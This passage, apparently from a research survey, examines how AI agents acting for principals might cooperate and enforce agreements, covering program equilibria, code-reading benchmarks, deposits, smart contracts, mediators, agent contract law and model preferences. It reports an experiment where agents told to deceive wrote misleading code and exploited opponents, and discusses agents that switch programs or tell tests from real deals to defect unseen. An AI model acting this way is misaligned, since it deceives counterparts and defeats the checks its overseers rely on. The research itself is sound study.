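
Each program could instead pick one of the others at random to simulate, but then it may not know whom to punish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example with three players, A, B and C. B and C can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. A can move 3 from B to C or from C to B. If B and C cooperate and A moves nothing, each player gets 6. If only B defects, B gets 11, and A can reduce this only to 8. If C defects as well, A can reduce B's payoff to 5, so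 A and C must punish B together to leave B worse off than if everyone had cooperated. But if A's program simulates C and sees it defect, A cannot tell whether C broke the agreement or was punishing B.

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The programs use it to simulate a repeated game:

1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below e. This is the number of imaginary rounds that have already taken place.
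2. If the count is zero, the program makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it simulates every program in every earlier round, by removing numbers from the front of the list before running it.
4. It now knows what each player did in each round, and responds as it would in a repeated game.

The simulations end because each one takes place in an earlier round than the program that started it. The programs cannot detect that they are being simulated, so they cannot cooperate in a simulation and defect in the real game. Cooper and colleagues proved that such programs can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the minimum the others could force on it. Without a shared list, simulation cannot reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's programs can, but it still works in the example because each player's payoff there is a sum of separate effects.

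These theorems show only that no single player gains by changing its program. In the dollar game, any two players can take the whole dollar, so two of them can change their programs together and share it, whatever the third player's program does. Although showing code can make an agreement binding, it cannot create a core division in a game like this one, which has none.

### What language models do with each other's code

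*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an early contest in which programs received each other's code, but the three most successful ignored it and played at random. In the AXRP interview, host Daniel Filan recalls a later contest in which many programs just looked for a phrase promising cooperation, which a defector could easily include. Language models can do more because they can interpret unfamiliar code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters in place of formal proofs.

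In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read strategies. Their SPARC benchmark contains 239 programs that people wrote to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model must predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In one version of the test, the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and in another they replaced every name with a meaningless string. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned step by step.

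| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The better models evidently followed the logic of the code rather than just recognising names. They were less accurate at predicting programs that act at random. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

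Even these scores might be good enough to support cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose B's program cooperates if it predicts that A's will. Let f be the chance that it mistakes a cooperator for a defector, and m the chance that it mistakes a defector for a cooperator. A gets 2(1 − f) on average by submitting a program that cooperates and 1 + 2m by submitting one that defects, so cooperating is at least as good if f + m is at most 1/2. If both error rates were 12 per cent, A would get 1.76 by cooperating and 1.24 by defecting. But nobody wrote the SPARC programs to fool a reader, and a principal who wanted to defect would try to make its code look cooperative.

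Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match lasted ten stages, and between stages each agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. They played either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a game in which two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to also avoid deception and exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

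Agents of every type generally scored best against the cooperative ones. The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses more often than the others and were the only type that often wrote code designed to mislead, but they did not score much higher than their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which types would spread if more successful ones became more common. In the coin game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

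This is weak evidence that showing code produces cooperation. Each stage of the Prisoner's Dilemma lasted ten rounds, so the agents could reward and punish each other without reading any code. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, often resembling tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which agents that learned by trial and error did not learn to cooperate even though they were transparent to each other.

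Glass used a language model to interpret strategies written in plain English instead of code. In each encounter, one player could split a sum equally with the other or keep it all. The model read both players' strategies and decided which choice that player's strategy implied. Of the nine strategies, sharing with anyone who would share in return did best, always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. When two players would each share only if the other would, both sharing and both taking would be consistent with their strategies, and the model had them share. Principals who used this method would have to agree on a model to interpret their strategies and trust its judgement.

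### From submitted programs to deployed agents

In these models, a player cannot interfere after submitting a program, but the principal of a real AI agent usually can. Real agents are also harder to read than the programs in the theory.

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Another program can compare two files of weights, but it cannot read a bargaining strategy from them. Two agents that use the same weights and instructions could recognise each other as copies, but principals with different budgets and aims will give their agents different instructions. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that cooperate if they are similar enough, without being exact copies.

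Simulation requires a copy of the other agent, or at least permission to run it many times. Anyone with that access can also test offers to find the lowest price the agent would accept. Oesterheld notes that owners of trading programs keep them secret for a similar reason.

A principal can avoid some of these problems by having a model write a short program, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, and committing to the program instead of the model. Others can then read exactly what the program will do, but it can handle only situations the model anticipated.

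*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that recent models' reasoning has become a less reliable guide to their behavior. An agent's visible reasoning therefore cannot replace readable code.

Reading an agent's program, however clear it is, doesn't help if a different program makes the decision. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always switch to a program that does what they want and looks the same to the other player, pure program equilibria can produce only pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect. If B never raises a false alarm, B must have at least a 1/2 chance of noticing a switch to make cooperation worthwhile for A.

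Secure hardware can help through remote attestation. Some processors can compute a digital fingerprint of the software they have loaded and sign it with a key that the manufacturer built in. B can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program it has read. B then has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip, but not A.

For a language model, the fingerprint would have to cover the weights, the instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools. It would show which system was running but not how it would behave. A principal who obtained a valid fingerprint could still change the instructions afterwards, unless the hardware prevented changes or B checked again before each important step. A web page or message that the agent reads may also change what it does, even though its software stays the same.

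Without attestation, B could send A's agent test questions and compare its answers with those of the model A claims to use. Duclaux and colleagues point out that A can still defect undetected on any input outside the tests. Testing therefore deters defection only if A's agent cannot tell a test from a real deal.

The program must also control whatever A has promised. In the three-agent example, suppose A proves that if its program receives 90 dollars, it will pay B and C the 50 dollars they are owed. If the client pays A's principal directly, the program has nothing to pass on. B and C need the payment to go to an account that only the program controls, such as a smart contract. They also need some way to stop A's principal from asking the client to pay elsewhere.

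## Can contracts, escrow and platforms enforce agreements between AI agents?

Suppose the client pays A's principal, who keeps all 90 dollars. B and C then need somebody who can make the principal pay them. Any enforcer has to know what the parties agreed, find out whether they did it, and penalize any party that didn't. Agents that negotiate in writing leave a record of the terms, so the first task is usually easy. Enforcers differ much more in what they can observe and in how much they can make a party lose.

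### Deposits

The simplest consequence is to keep money that a party has already handed over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2 each, breaking an agreement to cooperate gains 1. Suppose each player leaves a deposit D with a third party, who notices a breach with probability p and then keeps the deposit. A player that breaks the agreement gains 1 and loses pD on average, so the deposit deters it when

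pD ≥ 1.

If the third party notices half of all breaches, a deposit of 2 is enough. If it notices only one in ten, the deposit must be 10, five times what each player earns from the deal.

Honest agents get their deposits back, but they can't use the money in the meantime. An agent with 100 to spend can have only ten deals open at once if each needs a deposit of 10. An agent that can't afford the deposit cannot make a credible promise, even one it would keep.

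The third party may also keep the deposit of a player that cooperated, by mistake. If this happens with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)D ≥ 1. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the deposit must be at least 2.5, and an honest player loses 0.25 on average. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, the deposit must be at least 20, and an honest player loses 1 on average, which cancels its entire gain from raising its payoff from 1 to 2 through the agreement. The third party could pay forfeited deposits to the other player so that these losses balance out, but then each player would have a reason to make false accusations. A large deposit can make up for weak detection, but it is of little use if the third party can barely tell honest players from dishonest ones.

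The principal usually has to provide the deposit, because the agent may have nothing to lose. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that people typically create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, so nobody can usefully punish it afterwards. They propose giving each agent a budget of money, time and computation, with software that stops the agent while it is running if it reaches any of these limits. If it delegates work to other agents, their budgets must fit within its own. Ye and Tan describe two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and helped run up a bill of 47,000 dollars. A budget would have stopped them much sooner, but it cannot make an agent finish a job that its principal would rather abandon.

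### Breach at a price

An enforcer doesn't always have to deter every breach. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposes contracts that either party can leave at any time by paying the other a price fixed in advance.

Suppose A needs a job done and could pay another supplier 60 dollars for it. B could also do the job, but B's time is equally likely to turn out to be worth 40 or 100 dollars elsewhere, an average of 70. Under a fully binding contract, B wants at least 70 and A will pay at most 60, so they don't sign.

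Now suppose A offers 55 dollars and lets B leave if B pays 10. If B's time is worth 40, B does the job and gets 55. If it is worth 100, B leaves and keeps 90. B gets 72.50 on average instead of 70. A pays 55 in the first case, and in the second it pays the other supplier 60 but receives 10 from B, so its average cost is 52.50 instead of 60. Both gain because B now does the job only when its time is worth less than the other supplier's price. With an exit price of 50 dollars, B would do the job for 55 even when it could earn 100 elsewhere, because leaving would net it only 50.

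The parties could instead agree to release B if it receives a better offer. B would then have a reason to invent one, and A would need some way to check. Sandholm and Lesser add that principals can't foresee every event that might matter, and that a contract covering many combinations of events soon becomes unmanageable. An exit price avoids these problems because B pays it whatever its reason for leaving.

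When both parties may get better offers, they can be too slow to leave. Suppose each has an offer worth 15 dollars more than the contract, and the exit price is 10 dollars. A party that leaves gains 5 dollars, but it gains 25 if the other leaves first and pays it the exit price. Each may wait for the other, and both may stay in a contract that neither wants. Sandholm and Lesser show that exit prices can raise both parties' expected payoffs despite this behaviour. The contract still needs an enforcer to make each party either do the job or pay the exit price.

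### What a smart contract can observe

A smart contract is a program that can hold the deposits and make the payments itself. It runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain, and its author cannot change it after deployment. Money sent to the contract can leave only under the program's rules. If the client pays 90 dollars into a contract that immediately sends 40 to A, 30 to B and 20 to C, A never holds the others' money.

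*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) uses smart contracts to make conditional promises. Each player deploys a rule that gives its action for every action the others might take, and deposits enough to cover the most it might have to pay. Another contract finds an outcome that fits all the rules, makes the payments and returns the rest of the deposits.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player has four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player, or do the opposite. If both players copy, either mutual cooperation or mutual defection fits their rules, and Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that the players get the outcome they both prefer, which is mutual cooperation. A player that switches to always defecting gets 1 instead of 2, because the other copies it. Both players copying is therefore an equilibrium. Copying is also safe, since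 a player that copies never gets less than 1. Unlike in program equilibrium, no player has to interpret another's code. However, if one player copies and the other does the opposite, no outcome fits their rules.

For shared projects, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the others' average contribution, rounded down. In the three-agent project to which Dixit and Olson's argument applied, this means contributing only if both others do. The rule has the same weakness as a clause that voids the agreement unless all three sign, because C may still refuse if it expects A and B to go ahead without it. A cannot change its first contract, but it can still go ahead without C by deploying a second one with other money.

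These schemes work because the promised actions are payments that the contract itself makes. A program on a blockchain can check balances and messages there, but it can't detect whether a parcel has arrived or whether B checked a report carefully. That information has to come from an outside source, called an oracle, which the parties have to trust much as they would trust a judge.

A contract for some digital goods doesn't need an oracle. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an escrow contract by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari in which the seller first publishes a fingerprint of the file. Changing any part of the file would change the fingerprint. Buyer and seller both leave deposits, and if the buyer disputes delivery, the contract checks the delivered file against the fingerprint. This check shows whether the buyer received the promised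 file, but not whether the file is any good. It also doesn't help if B has promised to write a report, because B can't publish a fingerprint of a report that doesn't exist yet.

Another contract, which Schwartzbach designed, uses an oracle only when the parties disagree. Suppose the price is 100 dollars.

1. The buyer pays 100 into the contract, and the seller sends the item.
2. If the buyer accepts it, the seller gets the 100. If the buyer disputes delivery, it must add another 100.
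3. The seller can give up, in which case the buyer gets its 200 back, or add 100 of its own and call the oracle.
4. Whichever party the oracle judges honest receives 200, and the other receives nothing.

If the oracle is wrong one time in ten, a buyer that received the item but disputes delivery will lose 200 nine times in ten when the seller calls the oracle, an average loss of 180. Accepting the item would have cost 100. A seller that sent nothing and calls the oracle gains 100 one time in ten and loses 100 otherwise, an average loss of 80. Both do better by being honest, so they should rarely need the oracle. If the oracle is wrong four times in ten, cheating costs each of them only 20 on average, and if it is wrong half the time, cheating costs nothing. An oracle may rarely be wrong about whether a file arrived, but it could easily be wrong four times in ten about how carefully somebody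 worked.

### The advantage of committing first

Smart contracts enforce threats as reliably as promises. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models deploying a contract as a way for a player to remove some of its own later moves. Suppose B can give A a coin, and A can then choose to ruin them both. Without a contract, B keeps the coin, because A would not ruin itself over a coin. If A first deploys a contract that ruins them both unless B hands over the coin, B hands it over to avoid ruin.

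Deploying first is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can deploy a contract that commits it to nothing. A contract can also depend on contracts that others deploy later, so the first player can punish the others for their commitments as well as their actions.

In the three-agent example, if A moves first and binds itself to work only if it gets 59 of the 90 dollars, B and C can share 31 with A or 30 without it, so no alternative is better for both. By the same method, B could keep 41 if it moved first, and C could keep 29 if it moved first. Each of these outcomes can be in the core, so the agreement may still be efficient and stable. But A's share now depends on who deploys a contract first, unlike its Shapley value of 38, which depends only on what each group can earn.

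*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how a bidder can use such a contract against an auctioneer. Suppose an auctioneer is selling two identical items to three bidders, who value an item at 6, 8 and 10 dollars. Each winner pays its own bid. Normally the two bidders with the higher valuations each bid just over 6 dollars and win. Now the bidder with the 10-dollar valuation commits to bid 2 cents if the other two commit to bid 1 cent each, and to bid just over 6 dollars otherwise. If they agree, that bidder gets one item for 2 cents, and the other two have an equal chance of getting the second for 1 cent. The bidder with the 8-dollar valuation gains about 4 dollars on average instead of 2, and the one with the 6-dollar valuation gains about 3 instead of nothing, so both agree. The auctioneer receives 3 cents instead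 of about 12 dollars.

Sellers can do the same to buyers. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) models a buyer who meets sellers one after another and loses some of a purchase's value by waiting. If a purchase worth 1 dollar loses a tenth of its value at each step, the first seller can normally charge only 10 cents. With a suitable contract, the first seller threatens to undercut any later seller that doesn't commit to an even higher price. The later sellers comply, and the first can charge the full dollar.

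Landis and Schwartzbach thought in 2024 that this attack was not yet feasible, partly because most blockchains allow only a limited set of instructions. The attacks also assume that one party commits before the others can respond. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) leaves open what would happen if everyone could make such commitments.

Designers can look for rules that give the same outcome whatever order the players commit in. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's escrow contract fails this test. Suppose a file costs 100 dollars, the buyer values it at 150, and the buyer's deposit is 20. The seller can commit to deliver only if the buyer binds itself to dispute the delivery falsely. The buyer then loses its deposit but still gains 30, which is better than not getting the file. The seller gains nothing by doing this, so it would make the threat only to harm the buyer. Schwartzbach's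 contract passes the test, partly because a false dispute exposes the seller to the oracle's mistakes. The test is easy to apply when there are two players who see each other's moves, but impractical for large games in general.

### Mediators

A mediator acts for players who choose to delegate to it, following a rule that all players know. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the idea, and *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) applies it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both, but if only one delegates, it defects on that player's behalf.

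| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B each do at least as well by delegating to the mediator as by acting for themselves, whatever the other does, and strictly better if the other delegates too. Players can refuse to delegate, but they can't delegate and then defect, because the mediator makes the move. Ivanov and colleagues cite Monderer and Tennenholtz's result that every symmetric game has a mediator that makes delegating an equilibrium and achieves the largest possible total payoff.

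Since the mediator acts for the players, it doesn't need deposits or a way to detect breaches. But this only works for actions the mediator can carry out itself. A marketplace can collect the client's 90 dollars and divide the money, but it can't check the report on B's behalf.

Platforms might also intervene before the agents meet. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that principals' choice of agents is itself a game. In one example, two principals each choose an expensive or a cheap model to bargain for them. The second can also add a tool that looks up market prices, to improve its bargaining position. In equilibrium, both choose cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23.

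If the platform bans the tool, both principals still choose cheap models, but their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second principal is slightly worse off. That principal might prefer a platform without the ban, so this kind of mediation may depend on principals having no other platform to use. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, by contrast, players can choose whether to delegate.

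A platform can sometimes change behaviour by promising payments it never has to make. Suppose two principals get 5 and 3 if their agents both use ordinary language, 3 and 5 if both use a structured format, and −2 each if the formats differ. The platform promises 8 to any principal whose agent uses ordinary language when the other's agent doesn't. Ordinary language is then better for each principal whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform pays nothing. The promise works only if the principals believe the platform would pay.

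Choosing the right restriction can also be difficult. Using data on bargaining between 13 language models, Madmon and Tennenholtz calculate that limiting both sides to Google's Gemini models would raise their combined payoff by about 11 per cent, but only if the platform also excludes one outdated Gemini model. If that model stays available, both principals may choose it and end up worse off than with no restriction.

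### Who checks the platform?

The party that enforces an agreement can also cheat. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the two highest bids are 100 and 60 dollars, an auctioneer that sees them can add a false bid of 99 and charge the winner 99 dollars instead of 60. The winner sees only a price below its own bid and has no evidence of fraud. Similarly, a mediator that certifies which program an agent is running could take a bribe to certify a program the agent isn't running.

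Sun and colleagues, most of whom work for blockchain organisations, propose dividing the enforcer's power among many computers. They acknowledge that some of the problem would remain. Whoever assembles the next block of transactions on a blockchain sees other people's trades first and can profit by inserting its own trades just before or after them.

Users can check an enforcer with cryptographic proof that it followed its rules, or by monitoring it and penalising breaches. In 2023, such proofs could handle neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and made them 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems therefore relied on monitoring. Monitoring fails when a single breach can yield far more than usual, because the penalty has to exceed the largest gain. Sun and colleagues cite one such case that caused a loss of 20 million dollars.

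A platform that wants to stay in business has another reason to be honest. Suppose it holds $90,000 of its users' money at any time and earns $900 a week in fees. Stealing the money would gain it as much as 100 weeks of fees, so it will stay honest only if it expects to operate for about two more years, or if its users can sue it. A marketplace with large fees and small balances is therefore safer than one that holds large sums for long periods.

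Platforms also have to know whom they are dealing with. Sun and colleagues warn that software agents can create false identities more easily than people can. ERC-8004, a standard that developers proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in 2025, provides public registers of agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and independent checks on their work. It leaves payment and escrow to other systems. A's record can help B decide whether to trust it. But if A's principal can cheaply register a new agent after a bad review, the prospect of one deters a breach only when the breach would gain less than A's record is worth. A principal could also register fake clients to praise its own agent.

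### Who is bound when an agent signs?

In law, a contract between two agents binds the people or companies behind them. Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text for US state laws, covers automated transactions. Massachusetts's version, published by its General Court as *Section 14*, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Act. A principal therefore can't escape a contract merely because it never read it.

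The UN's trade law commission has drafted similar rules, which take effect only in countries that enact them. UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) covers both contracts written in computer code and automated systems that act without human review, including systems whose behaviour is not fully predictable. The parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the result was unexpected. The model law also limits when the other party may rely on an action that it knew, or should have known, the user did not expect.

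In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that trades made by a program were binding, even though the price was about 250 times the market rate. A fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange had cut off its supply of market prices, and B2C2's trading program then sold ether at the price its programmer had set for such an emergency. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, which the majority held was a breach of contract. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer had known and intended, because the program only followed the programmer's instructions. This test is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, since perhaps nobody chose the price it offers.

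Courts can judge the quality of work better than a smart contract can, and they can seize a principal's property even if the principal never left a deposit. But if C is owed 20 dollars and a lawsuit would cost C 200, A's principal has little reason to fear being sued. For small deals, escrow is more credible because the account already holds the money. The parties can reserve the courts for large deals and for disputes with the platform itself.

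A court will also refuse to enforce some agreements that a smart contract would carry out. If the three sellers agree to form an illegal cartel, none of them can sue a member that sells too much. They could instead put deposits into a smart contract that pays out according to their recorded sales, although the authorities might still prosecute them.

A court also needs a defendant, and a public register may show that the same agent signed two contracts without showing who its principal is. If A's principal is anonymous, or lives where B and C cannot sue, B and C have only whatever deposit or payment they secured before starting work.

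## Do AI agents have anything like transferable utility?

When A receives 40 of the 90 dollars, the money goes to A's principal. Whether A itself is better off is a separate question that may have no answer. So we have to decide whose utility to count before asking whether AI agents can transfer it. We could count the principal's utility, the objective that a developer or principal gave the agent, or any preferences the agent has of its own.

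Suppose A's principal wants profit and has told A to get as many reports accepted as it can. The language model behind A prefers creative work to sorting lists when given a free choice. If B pays 10 dollars into the principal's account, the principal is 10 dollars better off. The payment serves A's objective only if A can spend it on getting more reports accepted, and it doesn't satisfy the model's preference for creative work.

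### Agents that act for firms

Transferable utility is most plausible when the players are firms and their agents only bargain for them. A firm cares mainly about money, so it can usually put a price on a plan. If its agents make many small deals, the firm can also act as if it were risk-neutral about each one. Suppose a risk-averse principal's utility is the logarithm of its wealth. With a million dollars, it values a coin toss between 0 and 100 dollars at only about a tenth of a cent less than the average of 50. With 200 dollars, it values the same toss at about 45.

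Spending caps weaken this case. A cap on a single payment puts a kink in the frontier, as before, and a cap on total spending also changes what a dollar is worth. Suppose A has 40 dollars left in its budget and could spend it on data worth 60 dollars to its principal. If A pays the 40 dollars to B instead, A's principal loses 60 dollars of value and B's principal gains only 40.

Limited liability can encourage risk-taking, the opposite problem to risk aversion. A company with only 30 dollars to lose would welcome an even chance of gaining or losing 100, because it would gain 35 on average while its creditors would lose 35. A promise from this company to pay 100 dollars may also be worth only 30 to the recipient.

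Some principals also care about things that money does not replace, such as patients' privacy. A hospital that never shares patient records rules out some joint plans, but it can still divide the gains from the remaining plans in money, so an absolute rule need not prevent utility from being transferable. Transferable utility is a poor assumption when the agreement determines how much privacy the hospital keeps and the price it would accept for losing some depends on how rich it is.

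The agent also has to know what its principal wants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect this knowledge to be incomplete, because nobody can specify their preferences over every choice an agent might face. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether language models infer the missing preferences in a way that fits quasi-linear utility. They gave six models a person's description of their own preferences and asked for dollar values of flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

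They asked models both the most the person would pay for an item and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the person indifferent between it and another. Suppose a model answers that the person would pay at most 300 dollars for one flight and 240 for another. If both cost 200, the second would have to be 60 dollars cheaper to be equally attractive, so the model's answers are inconsistent if it says 25 when asked directly how large the price cut must be.

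Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies, particularly between the two kinds of question, and averaging the models' answers did not remove them. An agent that uses one kind of question to value a plan and the other to set compensation may therefore misjudge whether its principal gains. The test measured only whether the answers were consistent with each other, so the person's real preferences could still be quasi-linear. Inconsistent answers should be less of a problem for firms when their agents can calculate profit from accounts.

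### What could one agent pass to another?

A principal may deliberately give its agent an objective that differs from its own. Hadfield and Koh note that principals often do better with a negotiator who is less desperate to reach agreement, and that they can choose an AI agent's preferences more freely than a person's. If every principal does this, the agents may miss deals that would have benefited all the principals.

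If an agent's objective is what counts, a payment has to help the agent pursue that objective. Hadfield and Koh observe that people use money to make informal long-term agreements efficient, but developers typically train agents on narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. They ask what kind of money or record-keeping could make such agreements efficient for agents.

Ordinary money can make utility transferable between AI agents if they may spend it on their goals. Suppose A can serve another customer for 2 dollars and B for 5. Ten dollars then lets A serve five more customers and B two more. If both objectives are measured in dollars, each dollar is worth the same to A and B, and utility is transferable as long as those costs stay constant and both agents have money to pay with. More money is useless to A if it has already reached every customer it can serve.

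Computing time is harder to use as a common unit. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and an agent that can use more tokens can reason for longer. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a principal who pays an agent by results, and treats the agent's token budget as its effort. Suppose A and B share a fixed budget of 200,000 tokens, and each is trying to solve its own problem.

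| Tokens for A | Tokens for B | A's chance of success | B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 70% | 70% |
| 150,000 | 50,000 | 80% | 50% |
| 200,000 | 0 | 85% | 0% |

If B gives up 50,000 tokens to A, B's chance of success falls by 20 percentage points and A's rises by 10. If B gives up another 50,000, its chance falls by a further 50 points and A's rises by only 5. The frontier is therefore curved, and rescaling their utilities can't straighten it, because an agent that maximises its chance of success already has a fixed scale for comparing lotteries. If the agents could buy tokens at a fixed price, and both valued success and cost in money, each would buy as many as were worth the price, and they could then pay each other in dollars.

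Data access is also a poor way to transfer utility, but for a different reason. When A lets B read a database, A usually keeps its own access, so B gains without a matching loss to A. B also gains nothing from being given the same access again. Data access should therefore be treated as part of the joint plan, and the agents need something else to transfer as compensation.

Task credit could satisfy the conditions exactly. If a platform awards points for finished work, lets agents reassign them, and makes each agent's objective its number of points, an agent that gives away a point loses exactly what the recipient gains. Some experiments with language models use contracts of this kind. But utility is transferable here because the developer defined the agents' objectives that way, and the agents' principals may value the points quite differently.

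None of these units can compensate an agent for giving up something its instructions forbid it to trade away. Suppose A's principal tells it to maximise accuracy and to consider money only when two plans are equally accurate. If B wants a faster plan that is slightly less accurate, no payment from B can make A accept it. A and B can still exchange money, but there is no rate at which A would trade accuracy for it.

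### Do language models have preferences of their own?

An agent might also have preferences that nobody chose to give it. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

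They also calculated exchange rates between goods, by fitting the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to a model's utility for N units of each good. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

These curves describe consistent preferences with no constant exchange rate between goods. If b is 0 for two goods, and a is 1 for the first and 2 for the second, then 10 units of the second are worth 100 of the first, but 100 of the second are worth 10,000 of the first. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility. An agent that did this and valued money logarithmically would be risk-averse, so its coherent preferences would make it fail the risk-neutrality condition.

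Hadfield and Koh list this work among several studies in which models behaved much like the agents in economics textbooks. But they resist concluding that models are like those agents, partly because other researchers have challenged the idea that models have stable preferences. They also cite tests of strategic economic reasoning in which the best model of 2024 scored only 33 per cent better than guessing, though that result is weak evidence about current models.

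Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the tests more demanding in *AI Revealed Preferences* by having 20 models choose tasks and then perform them. The models picked the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They almost always preferred questions designed to draw out what models write when they are free to write what they like. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences.

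The models also had similar preferences, with a median correlation of 0.79 between two models' rankings of question types. Two agents that dislike the same work have little to gain from swapping tasks, so one would have to compensate the other to do that work.

It is doubtful that promising a model an outcome it prefers can work as an incentive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) measured the preferences of seven models well enough to predict 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. The models had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

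Judges who did not see the promises preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8 per cent of the time. The models may not have believed the promises of funding, but they did write worse texts when success would fund something harmful. An agent may therefore rank outcomes consistently without working harder to get the ones it prefers.

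Models' attitudes to risk are another obstacle. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments with different average returns and risks. Every model was risk-averse, but to different degrees. Their rankings were almost perfectly transitive, but moving an option to another position, or adding a clearly worse one, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. The models had to answer immediately with one token, and might choose differently if they reasoned first. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to show chosen levels of risk aversion, which suggests that a principal could obtain a nearly risk-neutral agent through training.

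Some models also favor equal splits of money. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had small and medium-sized open models divide a sum with another player who could not punish them for keeping it all. Most offered close to half. They described a model's utility as its own share minus α times the amount by which that share exceeded the other player's. If α is above 1/2, an equal split gives the model higher utility than keeping more. Their estimates of α ranged from about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could fit, compared with about 0.4 for people.

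Preferences like these can leave agents with nothing to bargain over. Suppose A and B have 100 dollars to divide, and each loses 0.6 units of utility for every dollar of difference between their shares, whoever has more. An equal split gives each a utility of 50. If A gets 60 dollars and B gets 40, their utilities are 60 − 12 = 48 and 40 − 12 = 28. Both prefer the equal split to any other, so the efficient frontier shrinks to a single point.

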